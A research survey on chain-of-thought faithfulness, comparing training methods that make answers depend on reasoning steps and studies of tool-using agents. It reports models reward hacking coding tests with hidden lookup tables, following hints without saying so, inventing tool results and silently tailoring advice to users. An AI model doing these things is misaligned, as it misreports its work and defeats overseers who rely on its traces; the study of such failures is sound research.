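Chen and colleagues used Lean, the soundest checker among these methods, and also measured how often Qwen3-8B was right when it answered without writing any paths. Comparing its accuracy with and without the paths gives a rough test of how much it relied on them. Before training, it scored 90.0% with the paths and 69.0% without them, a gap of 21.0 points. The gap was 20.3 points after training on the global reward and 20.1 after training with Lean's verdicts on each proof. The paths clearly helped the model, but training with Lean's verdicts did not increase that benefit. Accuracy is a crude measure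 of dependence, especially this close to 100%, and planting a false step in the winning path would be a better test. Still, if rewarding verified proofs had made the model much more reliant on what it wrote, the gap would probably have widened.

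## Training the answer to depend on the steps

Rewarding correct steps doesn't directly train the model to base its answer on them, but several other methods do. Most of these alter steps during training or make it harder for the model to go straight from the question to the answer, and they do little to check whether the steps are correct.

### A verdict in the model's internal states

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, tried to build a verifier's verdict into the connection itself. Their model processes a problem, a rationale and a short claim, such as whether Lean accepts a certain proof. A verifier supplies the true verdict *y*, and a simple classifier tries to predict it from the average of the model's internal states over the rationale. The training loss is

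$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}+\lambda_{\text{claim}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{claim}}+\lambda_{\text{cons}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}=-\log g_y\Big(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}h_i\Big)$$

The first term is the ordinary next-token loss, the second is the loss on the claim, and the third is the consistency loss. In the third term, *h<sub>i</sub>* is the model's state at token *i* of the rationale *S*, and *g<sub>y</sub>* is the probability that the classifier gives to the true verdict. Lowering the consistency loss adjusts both the model and the classifier, so the states over the rationale come to contain the verdict. The model may still not use the verdict in those states when it writes the claim.

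Ananthula and Kumarappan used a series of increasingly demanding tests. A correct claim shows little, because the model could have written the rationale as an afterthought. If a classifier can predict the verdict from the model's states, that shows only that the states contain the verdict. Swapping in another example's rationale tests whether the classifier responds to that text, and replacing the states tests whether the claim depends on them. The last test is to read the model's written explanations.

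In the Lean setting, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 1,000 short proofs. The classifier predicted Lean's verdict correctly for every test example, compared with about half without the consistency loss. However, the researchers had chosen each rationale from a pool of phrases that fitted the verdict, so the classifier only had to tell encouraging phrases from discouraging ones. When they attached a discouraging rationale to a correct proof, the classifier followed the rationale every time. The model wrote the right verdict in only 64% of cases, although the classifier could always predict it from the model's states over the rationale.

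The best causal evidence comes from a synthetic setting. The researchers ran a two-layer model on one example and replaced its states over the rationale with states from another example that had a different claim. In models trained with the consistency loss, the claim switched to match the other example in 73–89% of 64 pairs, depending on the version, compared with 31% without that loss. The model trained without the loss also got every claim right in ordinary use, so its weaker reliance on the rationale did not show up in its accuracy.

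In the code setting, the classifier could read properties of a program, such as its running time, from the states over the explanation with 98.6% accuracy, compared with 28.6% without the consistency loss. But the explanations described unrelated algorithms. For a program that sorts a list, the model correctly labelled the running time and then wrote "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass." The explanations gave the right running time in about 18% of cases, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three options.

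The researchers deliberately trained this model on explanations that didn't match the code, so the bad explanations are no surprise. The more useful result is that the consistency loss could not correct them, even when its weight was 10,000 times larger. The classifier reached perfect accuracy within the first pass through the data, and after that its loss was zero at any weight.

Ananthula and Kumarappan conclude that model capacity isn't the cause, because GPT-2 failed in the same way with and without its original pretraining. But both versions had 124 million parameters, so the comparison can't show what a larger model would do. Some of the comparisons are also weaker than they look. In a setting based on the game of Go, the classifier's accuracy was 81.1% with the consistency loss and 25.1% without it, but the classifier used without the loss was untrained, so its low accuracy doesn't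 show that the information was missing.

The risk in the pens example is that the model's states over "12 × 3 = 36" indicate that a calculator would accept the line, but the model still gets its answer directly from the question. The consistency loss is zero in that case too.

### Penalising an answer that stays the same

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, turned the planted-mistake test into a training objective. In their method, Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization (CSR), the model writes a trace *c*, and a small second model, the editor, makes an altered trace *c*′ by changing something like a plus or minus sign. With *a*\* for the correct answer, the loss is

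$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p_\theta(a^*\mid p,c)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid p,c)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid p,c')\big)$$

The second term rewards the model for giving different answer probabilities after the altered trace.

Suppose the editor changes the last line of the pens trace from "36 − 6 = 30" to "36 + 6 = 30". After the original trace, the model gives 30 a probability of 0.9 and 42 a probability of 0.1. If it gives the same probabilities after the altered trace, the divergence is 0 and the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If the two probabilities swap, the divergence is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76. With *λ* = 0.5, the value Akter and colleagues used, the loss drops to −0.77. Training therefore pushes the model away from answering 30 after the altered trace, even though the altered line still ends in "= 30".

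The paper gives an example much like this one. A girl with $20 spends $8, and the editor changes "20 − 8 = 12" to "20 + 8 = 12". A model with ordinary fine-tuning still answers 12, but one trained with CSR answers 28. That number appears nowhere in the trace, so the model can't have copied it and presumably did the altered sum.

The table shows how often such edits changed Llama-2-13B's answer, among questions it had first answered correctly. The figures in brackets are accuracy without edits. ProofWriter is a set of logic problems.

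| Training | GSM8K | HotpotQA | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 22.4% (81.3%) | 25.1% (78.1%) | 19.8% (76.8%) |
| Process supervision | 45.7% (82.1%) | 43.2% (78.9%) | 41.3% (77.5%) |
| Process reward model | 52.3% (81.7%) | 49.8% (78.4%) | 47.9% (77.1%) |
| CSR | 85.1% (80.5%) | 84.6% (77.2%) | 82.3% (76.1%) |

CSR roughly quadrupled the rate of changed answers on ProofWriter and nearly quadrupled it on GSM8K, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Some of the effect carried over to problems unlike those in training. When the training data was GSM8K, the rate on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, was 49.3% with CSR and 28.1% with ordinary fine-tuning.

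These figures and the loss both count any change of answer, so a model that answers 7 after reading "36 + 6 = 30" gets as much credit as one that answers 42. Because every altered trace in training contains an error, a model could answer directly from the question whenever the trace looks sound and give some other answer whenever it detects an error. It would score perfectly on the test while ignoring its steps in normal use.

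Akter and colleagues checked whether the model had learned a simpler trick. After training on edits to arithmetic signs, it also changed 71.4% of its answers when an edit altered a comparison sign, compared with 12.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. On medical questions, it was more likely than before to keep its answer when an edit changed only the wording. But a model that only detects errors would also pass both checks. A better test would be to count how often the new answer is the one the altered step implies, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did.

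The two middle rows of the table matter most for the hypothesis about verified traces, because those methods train on whether steps are correct without training the answer to depend on them. Both roughly doubled the rate of changed answers which, taken at face value, is the most direct support for the hypothesis so far.

I would still treat it as a lead, because Akter and colleagues say little about how they trained the comparison models. Training a model to judge steps also teaches it to notice errors, and their measure can't distinguish noticing an error from relying on the step. Some of the numbers are also odd. Akter and colleagues claim gains of up to 70 points in the abstract, but the largest gain in their results is 62.7, and 81.3% is remarkably high for Llama-2-13B on GSM8K.

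### Keeping traces that an altered step disrupts

CSR reads the answer immediately after the altered trace. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, let the model keep writing instead. (They called an earlier version of the method FRIT.) They replace one step at a time with an irrelevant fact from a collection of about 350,000, reworded to match the style of the trace. In the pens trace, "12 × 3 = 36" might become "143 − 61 = 82". The model then writes the rest of a new trace, *c*<sup>(*i*)</sup>. The score for step *i* measures how much less likely the original answer *a* has become:

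$$s_i=\log p_\theta(a\mid p,c)-\log p_\theta(a\mid p,c^{(i)})$$

Swaroop and colleagues fine-tune the model on altered traces that score between 0.5 and 8, giving more weight to higher scores. They exclude traces above 8, which were usually gibberish, and traces below 0.5, in which the model had usually ignored or corrected the altered step. The loss covers only the text after the altered step, so the model doesn't learn to write irrelevant facts. A trace in which the model continues with "82 − 6 = 76" probably enters the training set, but one in which it writes "that should be 36" and goes on to 30 does not.

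To protect accuracy, the training also pairs the higher-scoring altered traces with the correct answer. The model may therefore learn to give the correct answer, 30, after writing "82 − 6 = 76". That is the kind of mismatch a filter for verified traces is supposed to remove, and learning it works against the rest of the training, which is meant to make the answer depend on the steps.

Each arrow in the table points from a comparison model to the model trained with LIFT. StrategyQA is a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts.

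| Model | GSM8K score | GSM8K accuracy | StrategyQA score | StrategyQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.16 → 1.71 | 50% → 41% | 0.07 → 0.72 | 77% → 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 → 1.33 | 90% → 87% | 0.09 → 0.45 | 87% → 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 → 1.12 | 90% → 90% | 0.03 → 0.58 | 87% → 86% |

A score of 1.33 means that altering a typical step makes the original answer about 3.8 times less likely, compared with 1.8 times for a score of 0.58. The paper's largest increase, 1,722% on StrategyQA, is from a starting score close to zero. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral's nine-point fall on GSM8K is well outside their margins of error.

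Swaroop and colleagues also fine-tuned the comparison models, but on questions and final answers without any steps. This training may have taught the models to rely less on their traces, so part of the gap could come from a weaker baseline.

A truncation score also rose for every model on every dataset, for example from 3.47 to 4.66 for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. This result is more encouraging because LIFT doesn't train on truncated traces.

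The researchers also tried the method with no weight on the correct answers. Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K rose further, to 3.14, but its accuracy fell sharply to 39%, and Mistral's fell to 24%.

### Weakening the route from the question

Jia and colleagues keep the traces unchanged and modify how the model learns from them. Their four methods all work within GRPO and change only the parameter update. The model still generates responses and receives rewards as usual.

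The update mask stops the answer tokens from attending to the prompt during the update, so training can improve the answer only through the trace. This creates a mismatch with generation, when the answer tokens could attend to the prompt. The gradient mask avoids the mismatch by leaving attention intact and only preventing the update from strengthening the direct connections between answer and prompt.

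The method that worked best overall, CoT Gradient, controls which tokens can change the parameters. A transformer multiplies its internal vectors *X* by matrices of parameters *W*. CoT Gradient splits that multiplication in two:

$$Y=(X\odot m)\,W+(X\odot(1-m))\,\mathrm{sg}(W)+b$$

Here *m* is 1 for tokens in the trace and 0 for all others, and "sg" means the program treats *W* as a constant when it computes the update. The output *Y* is unchanged, but only the trace tokens contribute directly to changes in *W*. The last method, FACT, adds a small disturbance to the prompt's internal vectors, chosen to hurt the model's performance as much as possible, and trains the model to perform well despite it. This makes information taken directly from the prompt less reliable.

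Jia and colleagues first trained Gemma3-1B, a very small model, on arithmetic questions that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under plain GRPO, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses and seldom mentioned them, and its accuracy levelled off at about 75%. All four methods made the model mention the guess much more often. CoT Gradient also produced substantially more correct answers when the guess was wrong.

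They then changed the guessed number either in the prompt or where it appeared in the trace, and compared the effects on the answer. As plain GRPO training continued, the copy in the prompt came to matter more. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the copy in the trace mattered about as much as the one in the prompt, or more. This is evidence that the answer causally depends on the text of the trace, but it concerns only a single number. A model that wrote "the professor thinks it's 33" and then copied 33 would pass this test without doing any arithmetic.

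In the second task, Gemma3-4B had to repair faulty programs and earned its reward by passing tests it could see. Every version learned to cheat by listing the expected outputs in a lookup table. The programs passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. With plain GRPO, the model almost never revealed the cheating in its trace and described ordinary debugging instead. The gradient mask did no better. The other three methods made the model write the lookup table in its trace far more often, and a larger model, Gemma3-12B, showed the same pattern.

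The third task, the DAPO-Math set of competition problems, is the hardest test because the training contained no hints. Jia and colleagues compared only CoT Gradient and plain GRPO, since the two masks needed too much computation with Qwen2.5-7B and such long responses. Both methods reached about the same accuracy. When the researchers added wrong hints afterwards, both models followed them about equally often. When an answer followed a hint, the share of traces that reflected the hint settled at around 90% under CoT Gradient but fell during training under plain GRPO.

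So the methods make shortcuts easier to see but do not necessarily stop the model from taking them, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. Seeing the shortcuts helps someone monitoring the model, because a person who reads a lookup table in the trace knows what the program does. But a step checker that only looked for errors might accept the shortcut, since copying out the expected outputs involves no false statement.

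### Traces that other models can finish

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, reward a model for writing traces that other models can carry through to the same answer. Their method, REMUL, cuts each trace after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines. Three "listener" models receive the question and the opening of the trace, and finish the reasoning themselves. If *a* is the original model's answer and *a<sub>ij</sub>* is the answer that listener *i* reaches from opening *j*, the reward is

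$$r_{\text{match}}=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\mathbb{1}[a_{ij}=a]$$

With three listeners and three cuts, the reward ranges from 0 to 9. It doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so a second stage fine-tunes the model on correct answers, without applying the training loss to the trace.

The table gives averages for Qwen3-14B over four sets of reasoning problems. The hint column shows the share of traces that cite a hint as the reason for a changed answer. The last two columns are versions of the truncation and planted-mistake scores. Higher values in these columns mean the answer depends more on the trace.

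| Training | Accuracy | Cites the hint | Truncation | Planted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Listener reward only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Reward for right answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| REMUL (both stages) | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Reward for citing hints | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 | 0.67 |

The listener reward alone improved all three measures of faithfulness but lowered accuracy by about three points. The second stage restored the accuracy and kept most of the gains in faithfulness.

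It isn't obvious why this reward should increase causal dependence. It measures whether a reader could get the answer from the opening of the trace, which is closer to sufficiency. The listeners also see the question, so on an easy problem they may all agree whatever the trace contains. A model could even get the full reward by stating its answer in the first few lines. That probably didn't happen often, because it should have lowered the truncation score, which rose instead.

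However, the gains are small, and the scores can be misleading. Sivakumaran and colleagues compute the last two columns from accuracy on altered traces, so a model that gets fewer answers right can appear to depend more on its steps. Lower accuracy may explain some of the gain from the listener reward alone, but it can't explain REMUL's gain, because REMUL made the model more accurate.

Using several different listeners seems to help. With one listener picked at random, the hint measure on the BBEH problems ended at 56.1%, slightly below the untrained model's 56.7%, and accuracy also fell. The hint measure reached 57.3% with three copies of Qwen3-14B as listeners and 59.3% with three different models. Copies of the model that wrote a trace may be able to follow it only because they share that model's habits.

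### Following its own errors

A model that always follows an altered step will also follow its own mistakes. If it writes "12 × 3 = 46" by accident, we would like it to correct the error. CSR pushes the model away from its original answer after an altered step, even if it would have reached that answer by redoing the calculation correctly. LIFT drops most traces in which the model corrected the altered step. Both methods may therefore make the model less likely to correct its own errors.

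Training the answer to depend on the steps could lower accuracy considerably on long problems. A model that gets each of ten steps wrong 2% of the time would get about 82% of its answers right if it carried every error through to the answer (0.98<sup>10</sup>), and about 90% if it repaired half of its errors.

The accuracy results fit this worry to varying degrees. LIFT without correct answers fits it best, because Qwen3-8B lost more than half of its accuracy on GSM8K as its dependence score rose. But that version was trained on traces that continued from irrelevant facts, so it may have learned other errors too. The listener reward lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by three points. CSR lowered accuracy by less than one point, which is hard to reconcile with a large loss of useful repairs unless Llama-2-13B made few repairs to begin with.

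Ordinary accuracy is an indirect test of the objection. A researcher could test it more directly by collecting wrong steps that a model wrote itself and comparing how often the model recovers from them before and after this training.

Supporters can reasonably reply that a model that openly corrects a wrong line is still path-faithful. A training method could therefore accept either 40 or an openly corrected 30 and penalise only a silent repair such as "46 − 6 = 30". LIFT would be fairly easy to change in this way because the model keeps writing after the altered step. CSR would first have to let the model write a correction.

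Visible errors can also be useful. When an answer depends on the steps, a wrong step is a warning that the answer may be wrong, and an outside checker can act on it. If the model corrects the error without showing the correction, it becomes more accurate, but the checker's verdicts become less informative. For some uses, such as reviewing a model's plans before it acts, it may be worth losing a little accuracy to keep that warning.

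### When the test becomes the target

Training a model on a measure of faithfulness makes that measure weaker evidence of faithfulness. In the last row of the REMUL table, rewarding the model for citing hints raised the hint measure by more than 12 points, but both of the other scores fell below those of the untrained model. A researcher who looked only at the hint measure would have reported a large improvement in faithfulness.

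The same doubt applies to CSR, because its loss rewards changes of answer after an edit and its main result counts those changes. The test with comparison signs used a new kind of edit but the same measure. The evidence for LIFT and REMUL is better because some of their gains appeared on tests that their training didn't use. Jia and colleagues' gradient scores are weaker evidence than their experiment with the professor's number, because CoT Gradient alters how gradients flow during training and the scores measure gradients afterwards.

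Measures of faithfulness can even conflict. *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward based partly on how the model's uncertainty about its answer changes during the trace, and penalises sudden jumps. In a faithful pens trace, the uncertainty might drop suddenly when "36 − 6 = 30" appears. Yu and colleagues' causal-importance reward would favour that late drop, but this reward could penalise it. The aims don't contradict each other, because Lv and colleagues say that they target "observable" faithfulness, meaning valid, grounded steps that agree with the answer, rather than causal faithfulness.

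A sensible precaution is to keep at least one causal test out of training, such as truncation for a model trained with CSR or planted mistakes for one trained with REMUL.

### Adding step checks

These methods and step verification could complement each other. In the ten-step example, halving the error rate to 1% would bring a model that follows every error back to about 90% accuracy. Verified traces might therefore make up for the accuracy lost when the answer is trained to depend on the steps. That dependence would also make the verdicts on the steps more informative about the answer.

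CSR already uses a checker, and its second loss term applies only if the checker accepts the original trace and rejects the altered one. On GSM8K, the rate of changed answers improved from 71.8% with a checker whose precision was 61.3% to 85.1% with one whose precision was 94.2%. But the checker only selects which edits to use. The loss covers the answer and not the steps, so it doesn't directly train the model to write correct steps. A team could fully combine the two approaches by adding the ordinary fine-tuning loss on verified traces.

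LIFT fits less well in its current form. A calculator would accept "143 − 61 = 82" and "82 − 6 = 76" because both are true. But if LIFT had attached the correct answer, 30, the trace would fail a check that compares its last line with the answer. A team could instead pair correct answers with verified traces and use the altered traces to train the answer to depend on the steps, so that no example would train the model to contradict its last line.

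Jia and colleagues' methods are the easiest to combine with verification because they change the update and leave the reward alone. The researchers note that the reward could in principle be changed too, so a calculator or Lean could score the steps while CoT Gradient controlled the update. In their own experiments, they rewarded only correct answers and passed tests.

Training could also combine a step reward with REMUL's listener reward, but the step reward may need its own training stage. When Sivakumaran and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with one combined reward for matching the listeners and for being right, average accuracy and the hint measure both ended lower than before training. They got better results by training for the two goals in separate stages.

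## Tool calls and executed programs in the trace

A developer who wants the answer to depend on the steps can also have the model write a program, run it in an interpreter and use the output as the answer. In most current agents, the model instead calls a calculator, a search engine or a code interpreter partway through its trace, reads the result and writes the answer itself, so it can again give an answer that doesn't depend on the steps.

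### When an interpreter produces the answer

Three projects from 2022 and 2023 made program-executed answers popular. Program of Thoughts and Program-Aided Language Models had a model write Python. Faithful Chain-of-Thought mixed ordinary language with code in whichever formal language suited the task, then passed the code to a matching solver. For the pens, the model might write:

```
cost = 12 * 3
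bill = cost - 6
print(bill)
```

The interpreter prints 30. If an experimenter changes the 3 to a 4, it prints 42, even if the model would have answered 30 by itself. With *E* for the interpreter and *c* for the program,

$$a=E(c)\quad\Rightarrow\quad H(A\mid C)=0,\qquad I(P;A\mid C)=0$$

Anyone who has the program can run it to get the answer, so no uncertainty about the answer remains and the question provides no further information about it. The design therefore meets Jia and colleagues' sufficiency and completeness conditions for a faithful trace without any training. The answer also depends causally on the program. SymStep gets a similar guarantee by reading the solution to a logic puzzle from a table of accepted claims.

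Running a program guarantees that the answer comes from the program, but not that the program contains the reasoning behind it. A model that can do the sum in one pass could write `print(30)`. It could also compute `cost` and then print 30 anyway, so editing the first line would not change the answer. Anyone who reads the code can spot both shortcuts, which is an advantage over a shortcut hidden inside the network.

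The code doesn't show why the model wrote that program. If a professor's guess of 33 led the model to take off £3 instead of £6, the program would contain "- 3" and no mention of the professor. Comments and surrounding prose don't affect what the interpreter prints, so they can be wrong without changing the answer. The approach also works only for questions that a program can answer, which excludes much of what people ask language models.

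### When the model reads the results and answers

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, describe interleaved tool use as a sequence of turns. Write *t<sub>i</sub>* for the model's own text in turn *i*, *u<sub>i</sub>* for its call and *o<sub>i</sub>* for the result. With *p* for the prompt and *a* for the answer, the whole sequence is

$$p,\;\; t_1,u_1,o_1,\;\ldots,\; t_n,u_n,o_n,\;\; t_{n+1},\,a$$

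In the pens problem, the model writes that it needs the full price, calls a calculator with "12 * 3" and gets 36. It then calls the calculator with "36 - 6", gets 30 and gives 30 as its answer. It may still have settled on 30 before it made either call.

The route from the question to the answer can break in three places:

| Where it breaks | In the pens example |
|---|---|
| Choosing the call | The model asks for "12 * 4", or reports a result without making a call |
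| Using the result | The calculator returns 36 and the model carries on with 38 |
| Stating the answer | The model works out 30 and answers 33 |

Replaying the tool calls in a trace would catch an invented result, but it would miss a wrong choice of call or an error in the surrounding text. The calculator returns 48 for "12 * 4" whether or not multiplying 12 by 4 was the right step. Tool-call traces are therefore only partly verified.

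### Why training skips the returned text

Ma and colleagues train the model on its own text, its calls and its answer, but not on what the tools return. This is the usual practice, and in reinforcement learning it follows from the mathematics. The log-probability of a whole sequence splits into three parts:

$$\underbrace{\sum_i\log p_\theta(t_i,u_i\mid\cdot)}_{\text{text and calls}}+\underbrace{\sum_i\log P_{\text{tool}}(o_i\mid u_i)}_{\text{returned results}}+\underbrace{\log p_\theta(t_{n+1},a\mid\cdot)}_{\text{last text and answer}}$$

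The dots stand for everything earlier in the sequence. The middle part doesn't contain the model's parameters *θ*, so its gradient is zero, and changing the model doesn't make a calculator more likely to return 36.

If supervised fine-tuning included the returned tokens in the loss, the model would learn to predict a calculator's output or to write plausible versions of the web pages a search engine returns. It would need these skills only if it skipped the tool call.

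The text returned by a tool stays in the model's input even when it is left out of the training loss, so the answer can still draw on it. But leaving it out of the loss doesn't make the model use it, just as ordinary fine-tuning doesn't make a model use its own reasoning steps.

### Missing calls and wrong calls

Some agents report results from tools they never ran. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 mostly older models with simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. The share of runs with an invented result ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to at least 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B.

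The software around the model caused much of the failure to complete tool calls. In 462 of the 469 runs where a commercial model made no successful call, the model had written a call and a final answer in the same output, and the software accepted the answer and ended the run before the call could execute. With a different interface, the share of runs in which Qwen2.5-14B made calls rose from 61% to 93.5%. A team that collects tool-call traces for training should therefore compare every reported result with the tool's log.

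Gurram also changed one argument in an agent's first call, for example by replacing London with Manchester, and let the agent continue. Across 1,085 pairs of runs on seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Part of that rise is automatic, because the scoring program counted a run as wrong whenever the agent failed to repeat the call correctly, regardless of its answer. Of the 286 pairs that went from right to wrong, at least 135 had answers containing values that the correct call would not have supported, whether those values came from the altered call or elsewhere.

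### Replacing what a tool returns

Changing the result a tool returns is the closest equivalent to changing "36" to "46" in the pens trace. One advantage over editing the model's own steps is that a faulty tool could have returned the false value, whereas the model might never have written the false step.

An early version of the test, *Tools Fail* (2024), gave models a broken calculator. They tended to copy its wrong output and invent a justification, and were far less accurate than without a calculator. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) varied whether tool results were accurate, misleading or absent, while keeping the prompt and available actions the same. Agents that benefited from accurate results could do worse with persistently misleading results than with none.

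In the most detailed study, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on factual questions with web search, summaries written with the help of a second language model, and arithmetic with a code executor. For arithmetic, they multiplied or divided each returned number by 1 + *p*/100, with *p* between 1 and 100, and reversed the sign half the time. With *p* = 25, a returned 36 would become 45, 28.8, −45 or −28.8.

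The table gives averages for the most plausible kind of false result. The last column covers only the items a model got right without the tool.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Answers that adopt the false result | The same, for items the model got right alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second language model | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

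The last column is strong evidence of causal dependence, because the model could have answered those items correctly on its own, but the changed result still changed its answer. Models varied greatly. On arithmetic problems it could solve alone, GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60.2% of the false results, while Muse Glimmer-30B adopted 4.7%. On a subset of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted the false answer about half the time.

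This is a defect for users, as it was with the path-faithful model that answered 40. The cases where a model didn't adopt the false result are harder to classify. Most models made more calls when the results were wrong, particularly with the code executor, so some probably detected the error and looked for a better value. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) separates these possibilities for data analysis. A proxy alters the returned result but leaves the source tables intact, so the agent can check the result, and the experimenters can see whether the check changes its answer.

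Yang and colleagues also presented the same false information in other ways. When six models got a false arithmetic result from the code executor, they adopted it 40.2% of the time. They adopted the same output 1.8% of the time when it appeared as information from the user, and 3.8% of the time when it appeared under a heading for background material. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the conditions, such as whether the model had a tool. For search results, the source made little difference.

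Models can also rely too little on tools. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined wrong answers from four models on four sets of hard mathematics problems. For every combination of model and problem set, in at least 15% of the wrong answers, the tool had returned the correct result but the model had kept to its own reasoning.

### The right value in the trace and another in the answer

Yang and colleagues examined full reasoning traces from two Qwen models in arithmetic runs where the model had adopted a tool's false result. The traces mentioned a conflict with that result in 87.9% of runs for one model and 96.0% for the other. In 73.0% and 64.2% of runs, respectively, the trace contained the correct value, but the model still answered with the tool's.

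In these runs, the answer depended on the returned text but contradicted the model's own later reasoning. A single score for the whole trace would hide this. Someone reading only the answer would rarely learn of the conflict, since only 4.2% of final answers that adopted a false search or arithmetic result included a warning.

An agent can also compute a correct value but fail to give it as its answer. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested agents that operate a water chemistry simulator, whose reports can run to hundreds of thousands of characters. Some agents received the report directly, cut to a fixed length, while others had to look things up in a saved file. Both groups computed the correct value about equally often, but the agents that used the file gave it as their answer less often.

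### Admitting what came from a tool

A tool can also return information that influences the answer without settling it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) introduces FACE-Eval, a test of whether models disclose this kind of influence. It has 5,000 prompts that contain a cue about the user's preferences and 100 that don't. In one prompt, the model has to advise on a county board's vote about resettling refugees, and the cue indicates that the user is liberal or conservative. The same cue text appears either in the user's message or in a tool result. Some cues state the preference in a summary, and others leave the model to infer it from raw emails, notes or browsing history.

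One language-model judge read only the answer and decided whether it took the user's side. Another read only the trace and decided whether it stated an intention to tailor the answer. The main score is the share of answers that follow the preference without any such statement in the trace:

$$\text{unstated adoption}=\text{share that follow the cue}\times(1-\text{share of those that state it})$$

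If half the answers follow the cue and 40% of those traces state it, the score is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

In all 15 open models, unstated adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the cue came from a tool. Among answers that followed the cue, the share with an open statement was also lower for tool results in every model, by between 8 points (GLM 5.2) and 77 points (OLMo 3.1-32B). A second judge from another company gave different percentages but showed the same pattern.

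Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in seven of them and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models disclosed less about cues in the user's message.

These results concern whether a model discloses what influenced its answer. Gema and colleagues point out that their score doesn't test whether changing the trace would change the answer. The researchers also wrote the single tool call, so the models never chose to look anything up. Tailoring an answer takes little reasoning. The cue remains visible in the transcript, so the omission is less serious than if the influence were entirely hidden. A reader can see that the model had the user's emails, but neither the transcript nor a replay of the tool call would show that it tailored its advice to them.

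### Better answers from thinner arguments

Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, compared seven commercial models with and without a code interpreter. They collected 1,679 competition problems for which code is useful but can't supply the whole argument, and evaluated the models on 1,000 of them. With the interpreter, average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3%, but the written reasoning got worse on most measures.

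| Average over seven models | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Reference steps missing from the solution | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| Preferred by a judge in a direct comparison | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Score from a process reward model | 76.7% | 71.1% |

The researchers describe the decline as consistent, but the judge preferred the tool-using versions of Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini. Arithmetic errors became rarer, while unjustified leaps and assumptions became more common. The reasoning also looked worse in solutions with more tool calls, though those problems may have been harder. The researchers read 70 solutions with high-risk scores and found that computation had replaced necessary reasoning in 54.3% of them.

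This is a loss of justification, which is different from a loss of faithfulness. Suppose a model has to find the smallest value of an expression, tests a million inputs with a program and reports the smallest result. It hasn't proved that no other input gives a smaller value. But if it took its answer from the search, and the trace contains the search, the trace shows where the answer came from. A polished proof written after the search would be less faithful, even though it would score better on every row except accuracy. No one altered the tool's output in this study, so the results can't show which solutions depended on that output.

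Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to prefer solutions that use code to support a derivation over solutions that use code as a substitute for one. Both solutions in each training pair had the same intermediate and final results. A judge preferred the trained model's reasoning to that of the untrained tool-using version in 58.2% of comparisons. Accuracy barely changed (27.6% against 27.0%), and the process reward model's score fell from 85.9% to 83.3%.

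### Rewarding each call

Ma and colleagues' Tool-call Reward Model scores each tool call separately, so that a good lookup isn't penalised when the answer is wrong. DeepSeek-R1 produced the training labels by rating each call in 10,000 complete search traces on necessity (whether the call made real progress) and quality (whether its parameters were reasonable). A call counts as good only if it passes both.

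During reinforcement learning, the method compares each call with the calls that other responses made in the same turn. Comparing all the calls in a group together lowered accuracy, and the model learned to avoid penalties by making fewer calls. Rewarding quality alone led to too many calls.

The table gives average accuracy after training with GRPO. "Search" covers seven sets of factual questions and "Maths" covers five sets of problems.

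| Task and model | No tool, outcome reward | Tool, outcome reward | Tool, with each call scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | 23.4% | 42.3% | 43.5% |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | 28.6% | 46.9% | 48.6% |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.1% | 43.2% | 45.4% |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 42.8% | 52.2% | 53.7% |

Access to a tool mattered far more than scoring the calls, which added one or two percentage points. About two-thirds of the gain for the smallest mathematics model came from a single contest with 30 problems. The "necessity" of a call is a judge's opinion about the finished trace. Measuring it directly would require removing a call, or replacing its result, and checking whether the model still reached the same answer.

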